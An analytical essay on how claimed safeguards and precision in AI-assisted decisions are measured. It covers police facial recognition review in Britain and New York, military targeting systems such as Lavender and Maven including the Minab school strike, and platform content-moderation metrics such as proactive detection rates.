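British police cited human review as a safeguard when tests revealed racial bias in the software that searches custody photographs. The official *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* expressed confidence that "established training, processes and operational practices protect the public" from the bias.

In principle, people check the software's matches twice. According to POST, an operator verifies them before passing them to the investigating officers, who are then supposed to look for other evidence. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, was not convinced. It said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

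HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, investigated at the government's request and published its findings in November 2026. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relies on the *Guardian*'s reporting. Officers can use intelligence to decide where to look, but they need to confirm it before they arrest anybody.

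Inspectors also found that some investigators did too little checking before acting on possible matches. In a small number of cases, officers relied on a match so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Other users searched with blurred pictures or pictures containing several faces, which make the software less reliable. Inspectors confirmed that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, so weak checks will hurt those people most.

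These findings do not show that most investigators are careless, and "a small number of cases" may be accurate. But if officers acted wrongly on one in a thousand of the searches that returned a possible match, that would be about 216 searches a year. CaraComp reports that the police do not always log their use of the software, so a suspect might never learn that a face match started the investigation. When such records are missing, the absence of known victims is weak evidence of safety.

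The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, reached a similar conclusion after auditing several police forces. It found compliance "inconsistent overall", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*, and wanted better training, clearer records and staff who understood their responsibilities.

The police are meanwhile under pressure to search more. In 2025 HMICFRS itself urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to check images against the available databases before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. That advice is sensible if searches solve crimes that would otherwise go unsolved, but it also gives the same investigators more candidates to check, including in minor cases where they have the least time. A week before the inspectors reported, the government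 promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

### Wrongful arrests in New York and Jacksonville

The New York Police Department (NYPD) has stricter written rules. A second analyst must look at each match and a supervisor must approve it before detectives receive it. Department policy calls a match "solely an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest". Probable cause is the level of evidence American police need to arrest someone. Officials told reporters that face recognition is never the only reason for an arrest, according to Gothamist's *Legal Aid Society calls for investigation into NYPD’s use of facial recognition*.

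The city's Department of Investigation published a report on the practice on 17 November 2026. It found that the force largely complied with the city's surveillance transparency law but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping.

CaraComp's accounts differ on which unit of the force ran about 26,000 searches in 2025. *Biometrics* (2026) attributes them to the Facial Identification Section, and says that a different unit, the Intelligence Division, skipped the supervisor's review in about a third of its own searches. *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) attributes all 26,000 to the Intelligence Division. CaraComp also gives a figure of 8,700 unreviewed searches, which is a third of 26,000 and so is right only if the Intelligence Division ran them all. If it ran far fewer, the true number is far lower. On either account, the Intelligence Division often skipped the review that the force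 cites as protection.

Investigators also broke policy by searching with public photographs of celebrities in place of photographs of suspects. Comparing faces carefully would not help, because a candidate who looks just like the celebrity may look nothing like the suspect. A supervisor who asked where the picture came from could have stopped the search.

Senior officers have to approve any search of photographs outside the department's own collection, according to a letter from The Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer. CaraComp reports nearly 100 approved requests to run searches through the federal border agency. We can't tell whether this approval is a real obstacle without knowing how many requests those officers refused.

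The case of Trevis Williams shows how an error can get past several people. Police arrested him in April 2025 after using face recognition to look for the culprit in a Manhattan public lewdness case, and held him for two days on a charge of indecent exposure. Williams said he was eight inches taller than the man they wanted, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. His lawyer says prosecutors continued the case after the defence told them it had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. They eventually dropped it.

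Anyone who compared Williams's height with the description could have seen the problem in seconds. Perhaps nobody did, or perhaps each person assumed that someone earlier had. Adding more reviewers provides very little protection if each one trusts the previous reviewer.

Extra evidence can also depend on the original match. Detectives may put the software's candidate in a photo lineup and treat the witness's choice of that person as a second reason for an arrest. But the software chose the candidate for looking like the culprit, so an honest witness is more likely than usual to pick the wrong person. Police can then truthfully say that they didn't rely on the match alone, even though both pieces of evidence rest on the same resemblance.

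Legal Aid says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in New York in five years. If the police ran 26,000 searches a year, that is one known wrongful arrest for every 18,600 searches. A defender of the technology could reasonably call that rare, especially if the searches caught violent criminals. However, Legal Aid knows only about its own clients, and most searches probably don't lead to an arrest, so the chance that an arrest after a match is wrongful is higher than one in 18,600.

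Police in Jacksonville, Florida, made wrongful arrests after treating the candidates suggested by facial recognition software as probable cause in themselves, according to *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026). Human reviewers were present but did not carry out the independent investigation they were supposed to do.

### Telling review from a formality

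An agency can measure whether its reviewers have any effect on decisions. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of the software's outputs that reviewers reject. A rate close to zero is a bad sign unless the software is almost always right. A high rate can also mislead, as this table of invented reviewers shows. Each reviewer receives the same 256 alerts, of which 89 are correct and 167 are false.

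| Reviewer | Override rate | Correct alerts approved | False alerts approved | Positive predictive value after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 89 | 167 | 35% |
| Usually defers | 13% | 89 | 134 | 40% |
| Checks carefully | 60% | 85 | 17 | 83% |
| Rejects at random | 60% | 36 | 66 | 35% |

The careful reviewer and the random one have the same override rate, but only the careful one improves the results. The agency therefore has to follow up a sample of approved and rejected cases to find out which rejections were right. It can also mix known false matches into the normal work and count how many the reviewer approves. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures.

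Time per case is easy to record because the computer can log when a reviewer opens a file and when they decide. If half of the approvals take less time than it would take to read the file, the review is a formality. Long times prove less, since a reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. Comparing approvals with refusals is also useful. If a refusal takes 30 minutes of paperwork and an approval takes one click, the agency has given its staff a strong reason to agree with the software.

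The most informative test compares reviewers' accuracy with and without the software's advice. An agency could randomly assign similar cases to reviewers who see the advice and reviewers who do not, and score the software alone on the same cases. If reviewers with the advice do no better than the software, they are not correcting its mistakes. If they do worse than reviewers without it, the advice is making their judgement worse.

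In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Together they tended to do better than the person alone when the person was better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. As AI improves, the claim that a person checks its work may therefore become less reassuring, unless that person knows something the AI does not.

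A force could run a small version of this test on its old cases. It would choose searches in which officers later established who the suspect was, give the pictures to operators who had never seen them, and ask half of them for a judgement before showing them the software's answer. The force would need records of which searches it had run and what its officers did with the results, and the inspectors in both Britain and New York found those records incomplete.

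## Precision claims in military targeting

Armies often say that AI makes their attacks more precise. "Precise" has three meanings in war, and an attack can be precise in one sense but catastrophically imprecise in another.

### Aim, identification and civilian harm

A weapon's aim is precise if the weapon lands where its operator pointed it. Engineers measure this by circular error probable, the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the weapons land. The US Air Force gives a figure of five metres or less for its satellite-guided JDAM bombs. Identification is precise if the target is what the attacker thinks it is, such as a command post rather than a clinic. People also call an attack precise if it harms few civilians, which depends on who is nearby and how large the explosion is.

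A guided bomb steers towards its coordinates whatever stands there, so an accurate strike is not evidence that the target was correctly identified. In 1999 an American bomber dropped five JDAM guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which planners had mistaken for a Yugoslav military supply office. The bombs hit the building and killed three people. The CIA had used a poor method to locate the supply office, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at an old address.

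Suppose 95% of an army's missiles land where it aims them, and it identifies 90% of its targets correctly. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, 85.5% of the missiles hit genuine targets, and better guidance alone could not raise that above 90%. Better guidance can even make a misidentification deadlier, because a missile aimed at a school may do less harm if it misses.

An army can correctly identify a target and still kill many civilians by striking him in a crowded block of flats. Reported civilian death tolls also depend on who is counting. The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), but its count excluded everyone killed in American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific.

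A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions sets out three duties for attackers under the law of war. Distinction requires them to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if they learn that the target is not military. If they doubt whether a school is in military use, they must presume that it isn't. The United States and Israel have not ratified the 1977 text, but both accept the three duties as customary law.

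Whether a commander broke the law depends on what they knew or should have found out. A commander who destroys a school, honestly believing it is a barracks, may therefore have complied with the principle of distinction but still have breached the duty of precaution, and the missile's accuracy is no defence to that breach.

### The case for machines that obey the law

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that armed robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers. He reasoned that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed, and that it doesn't act out of panic or revenge. He also hoped it would not ignore information that contradicted its expectations, a failing that he thought helped explain why the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in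 1988.

Arkin's baseline was soldiers' actual conduct, which is sometimes poor. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

Arkin's design included an "ethical governor" that would check each proposed attack against rules taken from the law of war and the robot's orders before the weapon could fire. If the rules allowed the attack, the governor would estimate the civilian harm and look for a weapon or aim point that reduced it. If the expected harm was still too great, it would block the attack. Arkin did not expect the system to be perfect, and he later supported a moratorium on such weapons until they could outperform soldiers.

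Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist, argued in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) and other papers that a rule against shooting civilians is useless to a machine that can't recognise one. The law defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant, and no list of visible features captures that. A farmer may carry a rifle, and a fighter may be trying to surrender. Sharkey also divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. Software can help with the easy problem, which is choosing the weapon that harms the fewest civilians. The hard problem is deciding whether the attack is worth those deaths, and there is no agreed way to weigh the destruction of a radar station against the death of a child.

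Part of Sharkey's objection was about the technology of the time and has since weakened. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Project Maven, the American military's targeting software, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in bad conditions. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Machine vision has improved since then, so those figures are a poor basis for opposing military AI today. But even if software recognised every rifle, that would not establish which of the owners were fighters.

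The philosopher Peter Asaro would object to autonomous weapons even if they performed better than humans. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), he compared a lawful killing with a court's verdict. A court must have a person who weighs the case, and most people would not accept a conviction by software even if its error rate were low. Asaro thought that a decision to kill also requires a person's judgment, so nobody may delegate it to an automated process.

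Asaro's argument is a serious objection to the fourth step of the usual argument for a deployment, which is about who may legitimately perform the role. But if machines killed far fewer civilians, insisting on a human decision would lead to more innocent deaths, and the person deciding may be a frightened 19-year-old at a checkpoint, whose decision is little like a court's. The objection is easier to accept while nobody has shown that machines have such an advantage.

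Arkin was writing about robots that fire by themselves. The systems that armies have used in Gaza and Iran mostly propose targets for people to approve, and his best points apply less well to them because an analyst at a desk is in no danger of being shot. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, says that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". A machine without fear or anger can still rely on a false assumption, and Lewis warns that AI that merely copies current military tasks will speed up such errors.

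### Lavender

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation of a system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The score used surveillance data, such as whether someone shared a chat group with a known militant or often changed phones. At one stage the system had marked 37,000 people as possible targets.

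Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) repeats one officer's account of spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human". According to Abraham's sources, the main check was that the target was a man. This could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but it gave almost no protection to a man marked by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Thirty officers spending 20 minutes on each name could have finished in about ten weeks.

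#### The 90% figure

The sources said that about two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged that the system had marked 90% of them correctly, and the army then approved its general use. This figure is a positive predictive value, although the reports call it accuracy. Checking a random sample of marked people is a sensible way to measure it, and many police forces and welfare agencies have published nothing as informative.

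At a 10 percent error rate, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people. If the sample had 300 people in it, the margin of sampling error alone would be roughly 3.5 percentage points either way, so the true number could easily be anywhere from 2,400 to 5,000.

The staff were checking whether people were affiliated with Hamas, not whether the army could lawfully kill them. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil defence workers, who are normally civilians. One source complained that Lavender's training data had included civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If one in ten of the people counted as correct had no fighting role, only 81% of those marked would be lawful targets, and the number of errors would rise to about 7,000.

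The figure also applies only to one point in time and one threshold. Sources said the army lowered that threshold when it wanted more targets. People in a war also lend and lose their phones, so even if the software was right about a phone's owner, the army could kill someone else who was carrying it.

#### Civilians near the target

Abraham's sources said that the army often bombed junior militants in their homes, that it accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each one in the early weeks, and that it used unguided bombs to save expensive guided ones. If so, the attacks were imprecise in all three senses.

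Suppose that 100 strikes on marked men each killed 15 civilian bystanders, the lower of the two reported limits. The 90 strikes that correctly targeted militants would kill 1,350 civilians. The ten mistaken strikes would kill 160, including the ten men Lavender had wrongly marked. Avoiding those ten strikes would prevent only about a tenth of the 1,510 civilian deaths. A better algorithm could prevent few of the other deaths, because they resulted from how many bystanders commanders were willing to kill.

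#### The army's denial

The Israeli military denied much of this in a statement to the *Guardian*, which also published the officers' testimony. The military said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said it did not produce a list of people soldiers could attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that officers assessed the expected civilian harm for each strike. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes the military's general position that such systems are "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process".

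Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because the sources are anonymous and the army has not released its records. The testimony deserves some weight, since six officers gave it and several were describing their own part in the killing. The denial also leaves open the most important question, which is how carefully analysts checked Lavender's output. If Lavender was a tool for analysts, its effect depended on those checks, and automation bias is a danger even for people who have much longer than 20 seconds to make them. No one outside the army knows how many of the 37,000 it attacked.

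### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built on Project Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system works. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. A commander can request a list of targets, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. Maven then suggests which unit should attack each target and with what munition. After the strike, it can review the damage reports and draw up a new list.

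According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. The suggested targets were not necessarily the ones struck, because planners had compiled many targets years earlier. The White House counted more than 13,000 American strikes in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

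Officials have mostly praised the system for its speed. The head of the agency that runs Project Maven said it could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, and that a team of 20 using it had outperformed the 2,000 people who picked targets for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. If 20 people divided the review of 1,000 decisions an hour among themselves, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said humans would always make the final decisions. The White House also claimed that all 13,000 targets were legitimate.

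#### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had been part of the Revolutionary Guard base next door until the Iranians fenced it off and converted it more than a decade ago. Teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were phoning parents to ask them to collect their children.

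Counts of the dead differ. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that Airwars, a London group that documents civilian deaths, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children. Iran says at least 168, Klare says more than 170, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 in March. The Airwars count is the best supported because it is based on identifying victims by name.

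In the Minab strike, the missile seems to have been aimed accurately, but American databases still classed the building as a military facility. The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound. When reporters asked about the strike, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, replied that "we never target civilians". That may be true of Minab in the sense that the planners thought they were attacking a base, but it doesn't answer the main complaint that they should have known better.

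In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official database that planners use to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and government auditors had described long-standing faults in the system in 2020.

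The military had other chances to notice the school. Satellite images from 2016 showed that it had its own entrance and was fenced off from the base, and an image from December 2025 showed people playing in the yard, according to Yuan (2026), *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a Chinese state news agency report on a CNN investigation. Both MIDB and MARS carried warnings that planners must update the Iranian entries before using them. As the war approached, senior officials pressed for targets quickly, so analysts updated the most threatening ones first, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and had not reached the school's entry.

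Officials told CNN that senior commanders ignored the warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. If that is right, the commanders will find it hard to argue that they took adequate precautions, because checking a recent photograph was surely feasible.

#### The unpublished inquiry

These details come from leaks because, as of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not published its findings, according to O'Connor. It opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). In April the investigators sent their findings to Central Command, which runs the war. In July members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release them (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By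 October the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). Less than a month after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon had accepted responsibility and explained what happened.

The delay matters for targeting as well as accountability. Officials told CNN that Central Command restricted the evidence to a few officers while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. By early July, nobody had ordered the fuller intelligence review that normally follows such a strike.

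#### Whether people or AI were to blame

Many critics immediately blamed AI for the deadly strike on an Iranian school, but *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing blamed humans instead. The Guard base was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades, while the military used AI mostly for unknown or moving targets. People had missed the new walls and the separate entrance. A search of Iranian business listings turned up the school, so software that looked for such evidence might have saved it. Officials who spoke to the *New York Times* in March similarly called the strike "human error in wartime".

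Later accounts have been more critical of the technology. Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the building had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. In November, O'Connor cited several media reports that blamed overreliance on AI, along with outdated intelligence and the ignored warnings.

These explanations are compatible. People created the false record and failed to correct it, and the bombing of the embassy in Belgrade shows that they could make this kind of mistake without AI. But Maven made it possible to attack a thousand targets in a day, and checking targets did not speed up as much. If an analyst needs two hours to compare a target with recent images and public records, checking a thousand targets takes 2,000 hours, or about a year for one person and five weeks for ten.

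The Pentagon had also dismissed many of the people whose job was to prevent such mistakes. According to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), a programme begun in 2022 called for planners to map where civilians were before an attack, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian-harm staff fell from ten to one. A former official told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped work on the list of schools, hospitals and other places that American forces must not attack, which insiders already knew was out of date.

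Commanders are responsible for all of these decisions, so it is fair to blame humans. But that is not a good defense of the claim that Maven makes attacks precise. Maven is promoted mainly as a way to put all the information commanders need in one place, and the people choosing targets still didn't know that the building was a school.

#### Preventing such errors with more AI

The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want to connect the databases and have AI compare every target with public sources such as Google Maps. The software would pass anything suspicious to a person. This is a good idea because wrong flags would do little harm. Suppose that ten of 1,000 proposed targets are in civilian use, and that the software catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag nine civilian sites and about 50 military ones. At two hours each, analysts could check all 59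 in about 118 hours, compared with 2,000 hours for the whole list. Only about 15% of the flags would be right, which would be troubling if a flag stopped somebody's benefits, but here a wrong flag only delays a strike.

The software would still miss one civilian site, and commanders might trust that target more because the software had found nothing wrong with it. An army could also use the time it saved to attack more targets, and so make more errors in total. Commanders had already received a warning about the Iranian entries before they bombed Minab, so another alert will help only if they have to resolve it before they can fire.

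### Strikes without a record of AI use

To show that AI makes attacks more precise, a military has to compare attacks that used AI with attacks that didn't. The American military probably cannot make this comparison.

In February 2024 American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that month that machine learning had helped identify targets for the strikes. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres from a parked car. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

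When Airwars and the *Independent* asked whether AI had contributed to the mistake, a spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found no indication that anyone used AI in the targeting. The spokesperson then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. If the military cannot know this, the investigation's finding is very weak evidence that AI was not used. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and says that the military did not examine the technology used to choose the target in any of them.

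The statement was about one strike, and records may have improved since 2024. But if it is typical, it undermines any claim that AI has made American attacks more precise. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes, half of them with AI, and kills 100 civilians. AI may have greatly reduced the harm if the AI-assisted strikes killed 20 of them and the others killed 80, or greatly increased it if those numbers were reversed. An army that doesn't record which strikes used AI can't tell from its files which of these happened. Critics who say that AI has made strikes deadlier have the same problem.

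*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, reports 13,500 American strikes in Iran and says that Maven supported almost all of them. That leaves hardly any strikes without Maven for comparison. Investigators would instead need to know, for each strike, whether Maven proposed the target, ranked it or only chose the munition, and whether anybody changed its suggestion.

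Keeping such records should not be difficult. The agency that runs Project Maven already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products, and the military could copy that notice into each strike's file. The military would also need a reliable record of the civilians each strike harmed. Zhang reports that the Pentagon was developing a database to track such cases but stopped work on it in 2025.

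## Detection-rate claims in content moderation

Platforms keep much better records of their automated decisions than armies do, and the largest regularly publish figures from those records. They have often quoted a detection rate, which is the share of removed posts that their software found before any user complained. Because this rate counts only removed posts, it doesn't measure how much of the abuse on a platform the software catches.

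### How software moderates posts

The simplest method is to look for copies of files that people have already judged forbidden. The software shrinks each picture to a standard size and calculates a short code, called a perceptual hash, from features such as its patterns of light and dark. Similar pictures get similar codes, so the software can recognise a copy that someone has compressed or slightly cropped, but it can't recognise a picture that nobody has listed.

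Engineers train a classifier on posts that people have labelled, and it then scores each new post for hatred, nudity or whatever else the platform wants to find. The platform might delete the posts with the highest scores, send doubtful ones to a moderator, and show others to fewer people. Because a classifier learns the rules only from its examples, changing the rules usually means labelling new examples and training it again.

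A platform can give a large language model its written policy and a post, and the model identifies which rule, if any, the post breaks. Staff can change the policy and have the model apply the new version the same day. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two free models that apply whatever policy a developer writes. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples could be more accurate.

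A moderation filter strict enough to remove an insult also deletes posts that quote the insult to condemn it, and loosening the filter to spare those posts leaves the insult up. Scanning private messages is surveillance however accurate the software is, because it has to examine everyone's messages.

### The proactive rate

Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts. A platform's software finds 485, and moderators remove another 15 after users complain. The platform can report a proactive rate of 97% because the software found 485 of the 500 removed posts, even though the platform removed only 5% of the hateful posts.

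Write *S* for the number of posts removed because the software found them first, *U* for the number removed after a user's report, and *H* for all the hateful posts. Then

proactive rate = *S* / (*S* + *U*)

recall = (*S* + *U*) / *H*.

The proactive rate does not depend on *H*, so a platform can calculate it without any idea of how much it has missed. The rate can also move in the opposite direction from recall, as these invented figures show.

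| | Found by software | Removed after a report | Missed | Proactive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators act on 15 reports | 485 | 15 | 9,500 | 97% | 5% |
| Moderators ignore every report | 485 | 0 | 9,515 | 100% | 4.9% |
| Moderators act on 1,500 reports | 485 | 1,500 | 8,015 | 24% | 20% |

A platform could reach a perfect proactive rate by ignoring user reports. If it acted on those reports and removed four times as much hate speech as a result, its rate would fall to 25%. The rate is still useful for showing how much of the work of finding abuse falls on the people who suffer it.

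### Facebook's figures on hate speech

Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech was 23.6% when the company began publishing it. By 2021 it was above 97%, according to *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, by Guy Rosen, then the company's vice-president of integrity (Rosen, 2021). The software was doing far more, since Facebook's removals of hate speech rose from 1.6 million items in the last quarter of 2017 to 31.5 million in the second quarter of 2021.

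In October 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on leaked documents in which Facebook's own staff estimated that its automated systems were removing posts that generated only 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech on the platform, according to a summary by OODA Loop, a technology news site. This is a kind of recall weighted by views, so a post counts for more if more people saw it. News reports often treated the figure as a share of posts, but either reading is compatible with a proactive rate of 97%.

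A company spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the estimates covered only removals and left out measures such as ranking posts lower in people's feeds, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech*. Rosen conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He also defended the high threshold for automatic removal, because a lower one would delete more posts by people describing or condemning hatred they had faced. This is a good defence of low recall, but it fits poorly with the company's earlier advertising of the 97% figure.

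Rosen preferred to be judged on prevalence, the share of all views that are of hate speech. It was 0.05%, or five views in every 10,000, and had fallen by almost half in three quarters. Prevalence is the better measure because it includes hate speech that the software missed.

Prevalence is still an average, and some people see much more hate speech than others. If one user in 20 saw all of it, hate speech would make up 1% of what those users saw. The ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, had raised a similar objection a year earlier, when prevalence was about twice as high. It complained that the figure doesn't account for algorithms that show more hate speech to people who look for it (Fortune, 2020). The ADL also calculated that such a small percentage could amount to 10 billion views a week. Facebook answered that nobody should use the figure to draw conclusions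 about the average user's experience.

Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, objected that outsiders could not verify the 0.05% figure. Facebook had promised an audit by the accounting firm EY, which later found that the company had calculated its published figures as it said it had. An audit of that kind doesn't show whether the company's definition of hate speech is a good one. Prevalence also doesn't count wrongful removals, so a platform could bring it to zero by deleting every post.

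### Arabic and Hebrew posts

Meta, Facebook's parent company, commissioned the consultancy BSR to review how it had moderated posts during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. BSR reported in September 2022 that, relative to the number of users, Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content and had left up more Hebrew content that broke the rules.

The proactive detection rate was also much higher for Arabic than for Hebrew, even though Meta had a worse record of silencing people in Arabic. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Meta also sent some posts in Palestinian Arabic to reviewers who did not know the dialect. A contractor's employee put #AlAqsa on a block list after finding the phrase in an American government list of terrorist organisations. Al-Aqsa is the mosque in Jerusalem where much of the trouble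 had started. BSR found no deliberate bias, but concluded that Meta's actions had harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression.

Meta later built a Hebrew classifier, but a classifier's effect depends on its threshold. In October 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Instagram normally hid a comment if its software rated the comment at least 80% likely to be hostile. After Hamas attacked Israel that month, Meta responded to a surge in hostile comments by lowering the threshold to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories. If the scores were well calibrated, a comment that just reached the new threshold was three times as likely to be acceptable as hostile.

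### Wrongful removals since 2025

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish indicators of their moderation software's accuracy and possible rate of error, broken down by official EU language. This would not have helped with Arabic or Hebrew, since neither is an official EU language. The law also leaves platforms some choice about what counts as an error, and one convenient method is to count the decisions they later reverse.

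Suppose software removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. If users appeal 5% of the wrongful removals and win every time, the platform reverses 5,000 decisions and can report an error rate of 0.5%, although the true rate is 10%.

A ten percent error rate among removals is realistic. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that one or two in every ten of the company's removals may have been mistakes. He was arguing that Meta should remove less. Meta announced that it would stop using software to search for minor violations and would wait for users to report them, and that it would need to be more confident before removing anything. It also relaxed its rules, for example by letting people call gay and transgender users mentally ill. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that Meta would catch "less bad stuff" but would wrongly remove fewer posts.

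In its first quarterly report after the change, Meta said that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half, while the prevalence of bullying and harassment had risen slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. The relaxed rules make both comparisons less informative. For example, an insult that the rules now permit no longer counts towards the prevalence of hate speech, however many people see it. Other companies may have changed their approach too. Tech Policy Press found notable shifts in how platforms describe their treatment of hate speech to EU regulators.

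Platforms are meanwhile giving software more of their moderators' work. TikTok cut moderation jobs in Berlin and London in 2025, and defended the cuts by saying that automation identified and took down more than 85% of the content it removed for breaking its rules. Like the proactive rate, this is a share of removals, and it would be just as high if half of the removals were wrong. In March 2026, Meta said it would rely less on outside moderation companies, and gave more relevant evidence by comparing its newer AI systems with human reviewers. It said that in early tests the systems found twice as much sexual solicitation by adults as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. But success at spotting solicitation is weak evidence of how well the systems would handle political speech in Palestinian Arabic.

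### Scanning for child abuse images

#### Apple's "one in one trillion"

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photographs with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, pointed out that backing up a photograph was enough to start the scan, even if the owner never shared it. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

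This figure was about accounts. Apple's matching software, NeuralHash, could make mistakes about single pictures far more often, but Apple would learn nothing about them until an account had 30 matches, and an employee would then check those. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* quotes Apple's promise never to set the threshold too low to achieve the one-in-a-trillion rate. Suppose an account has *N* photographs, and each has a small chance *p* of matching by accident. The expected number of false matches is *λ* = *Np*. If the errors are independent,

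chance of at least 30 false matches ≈ 1 − Σ *e*<sup>−*λ*</sup>*λ*<sup>*i*</sup>/*i*!, with *i* running from 0 to 29.

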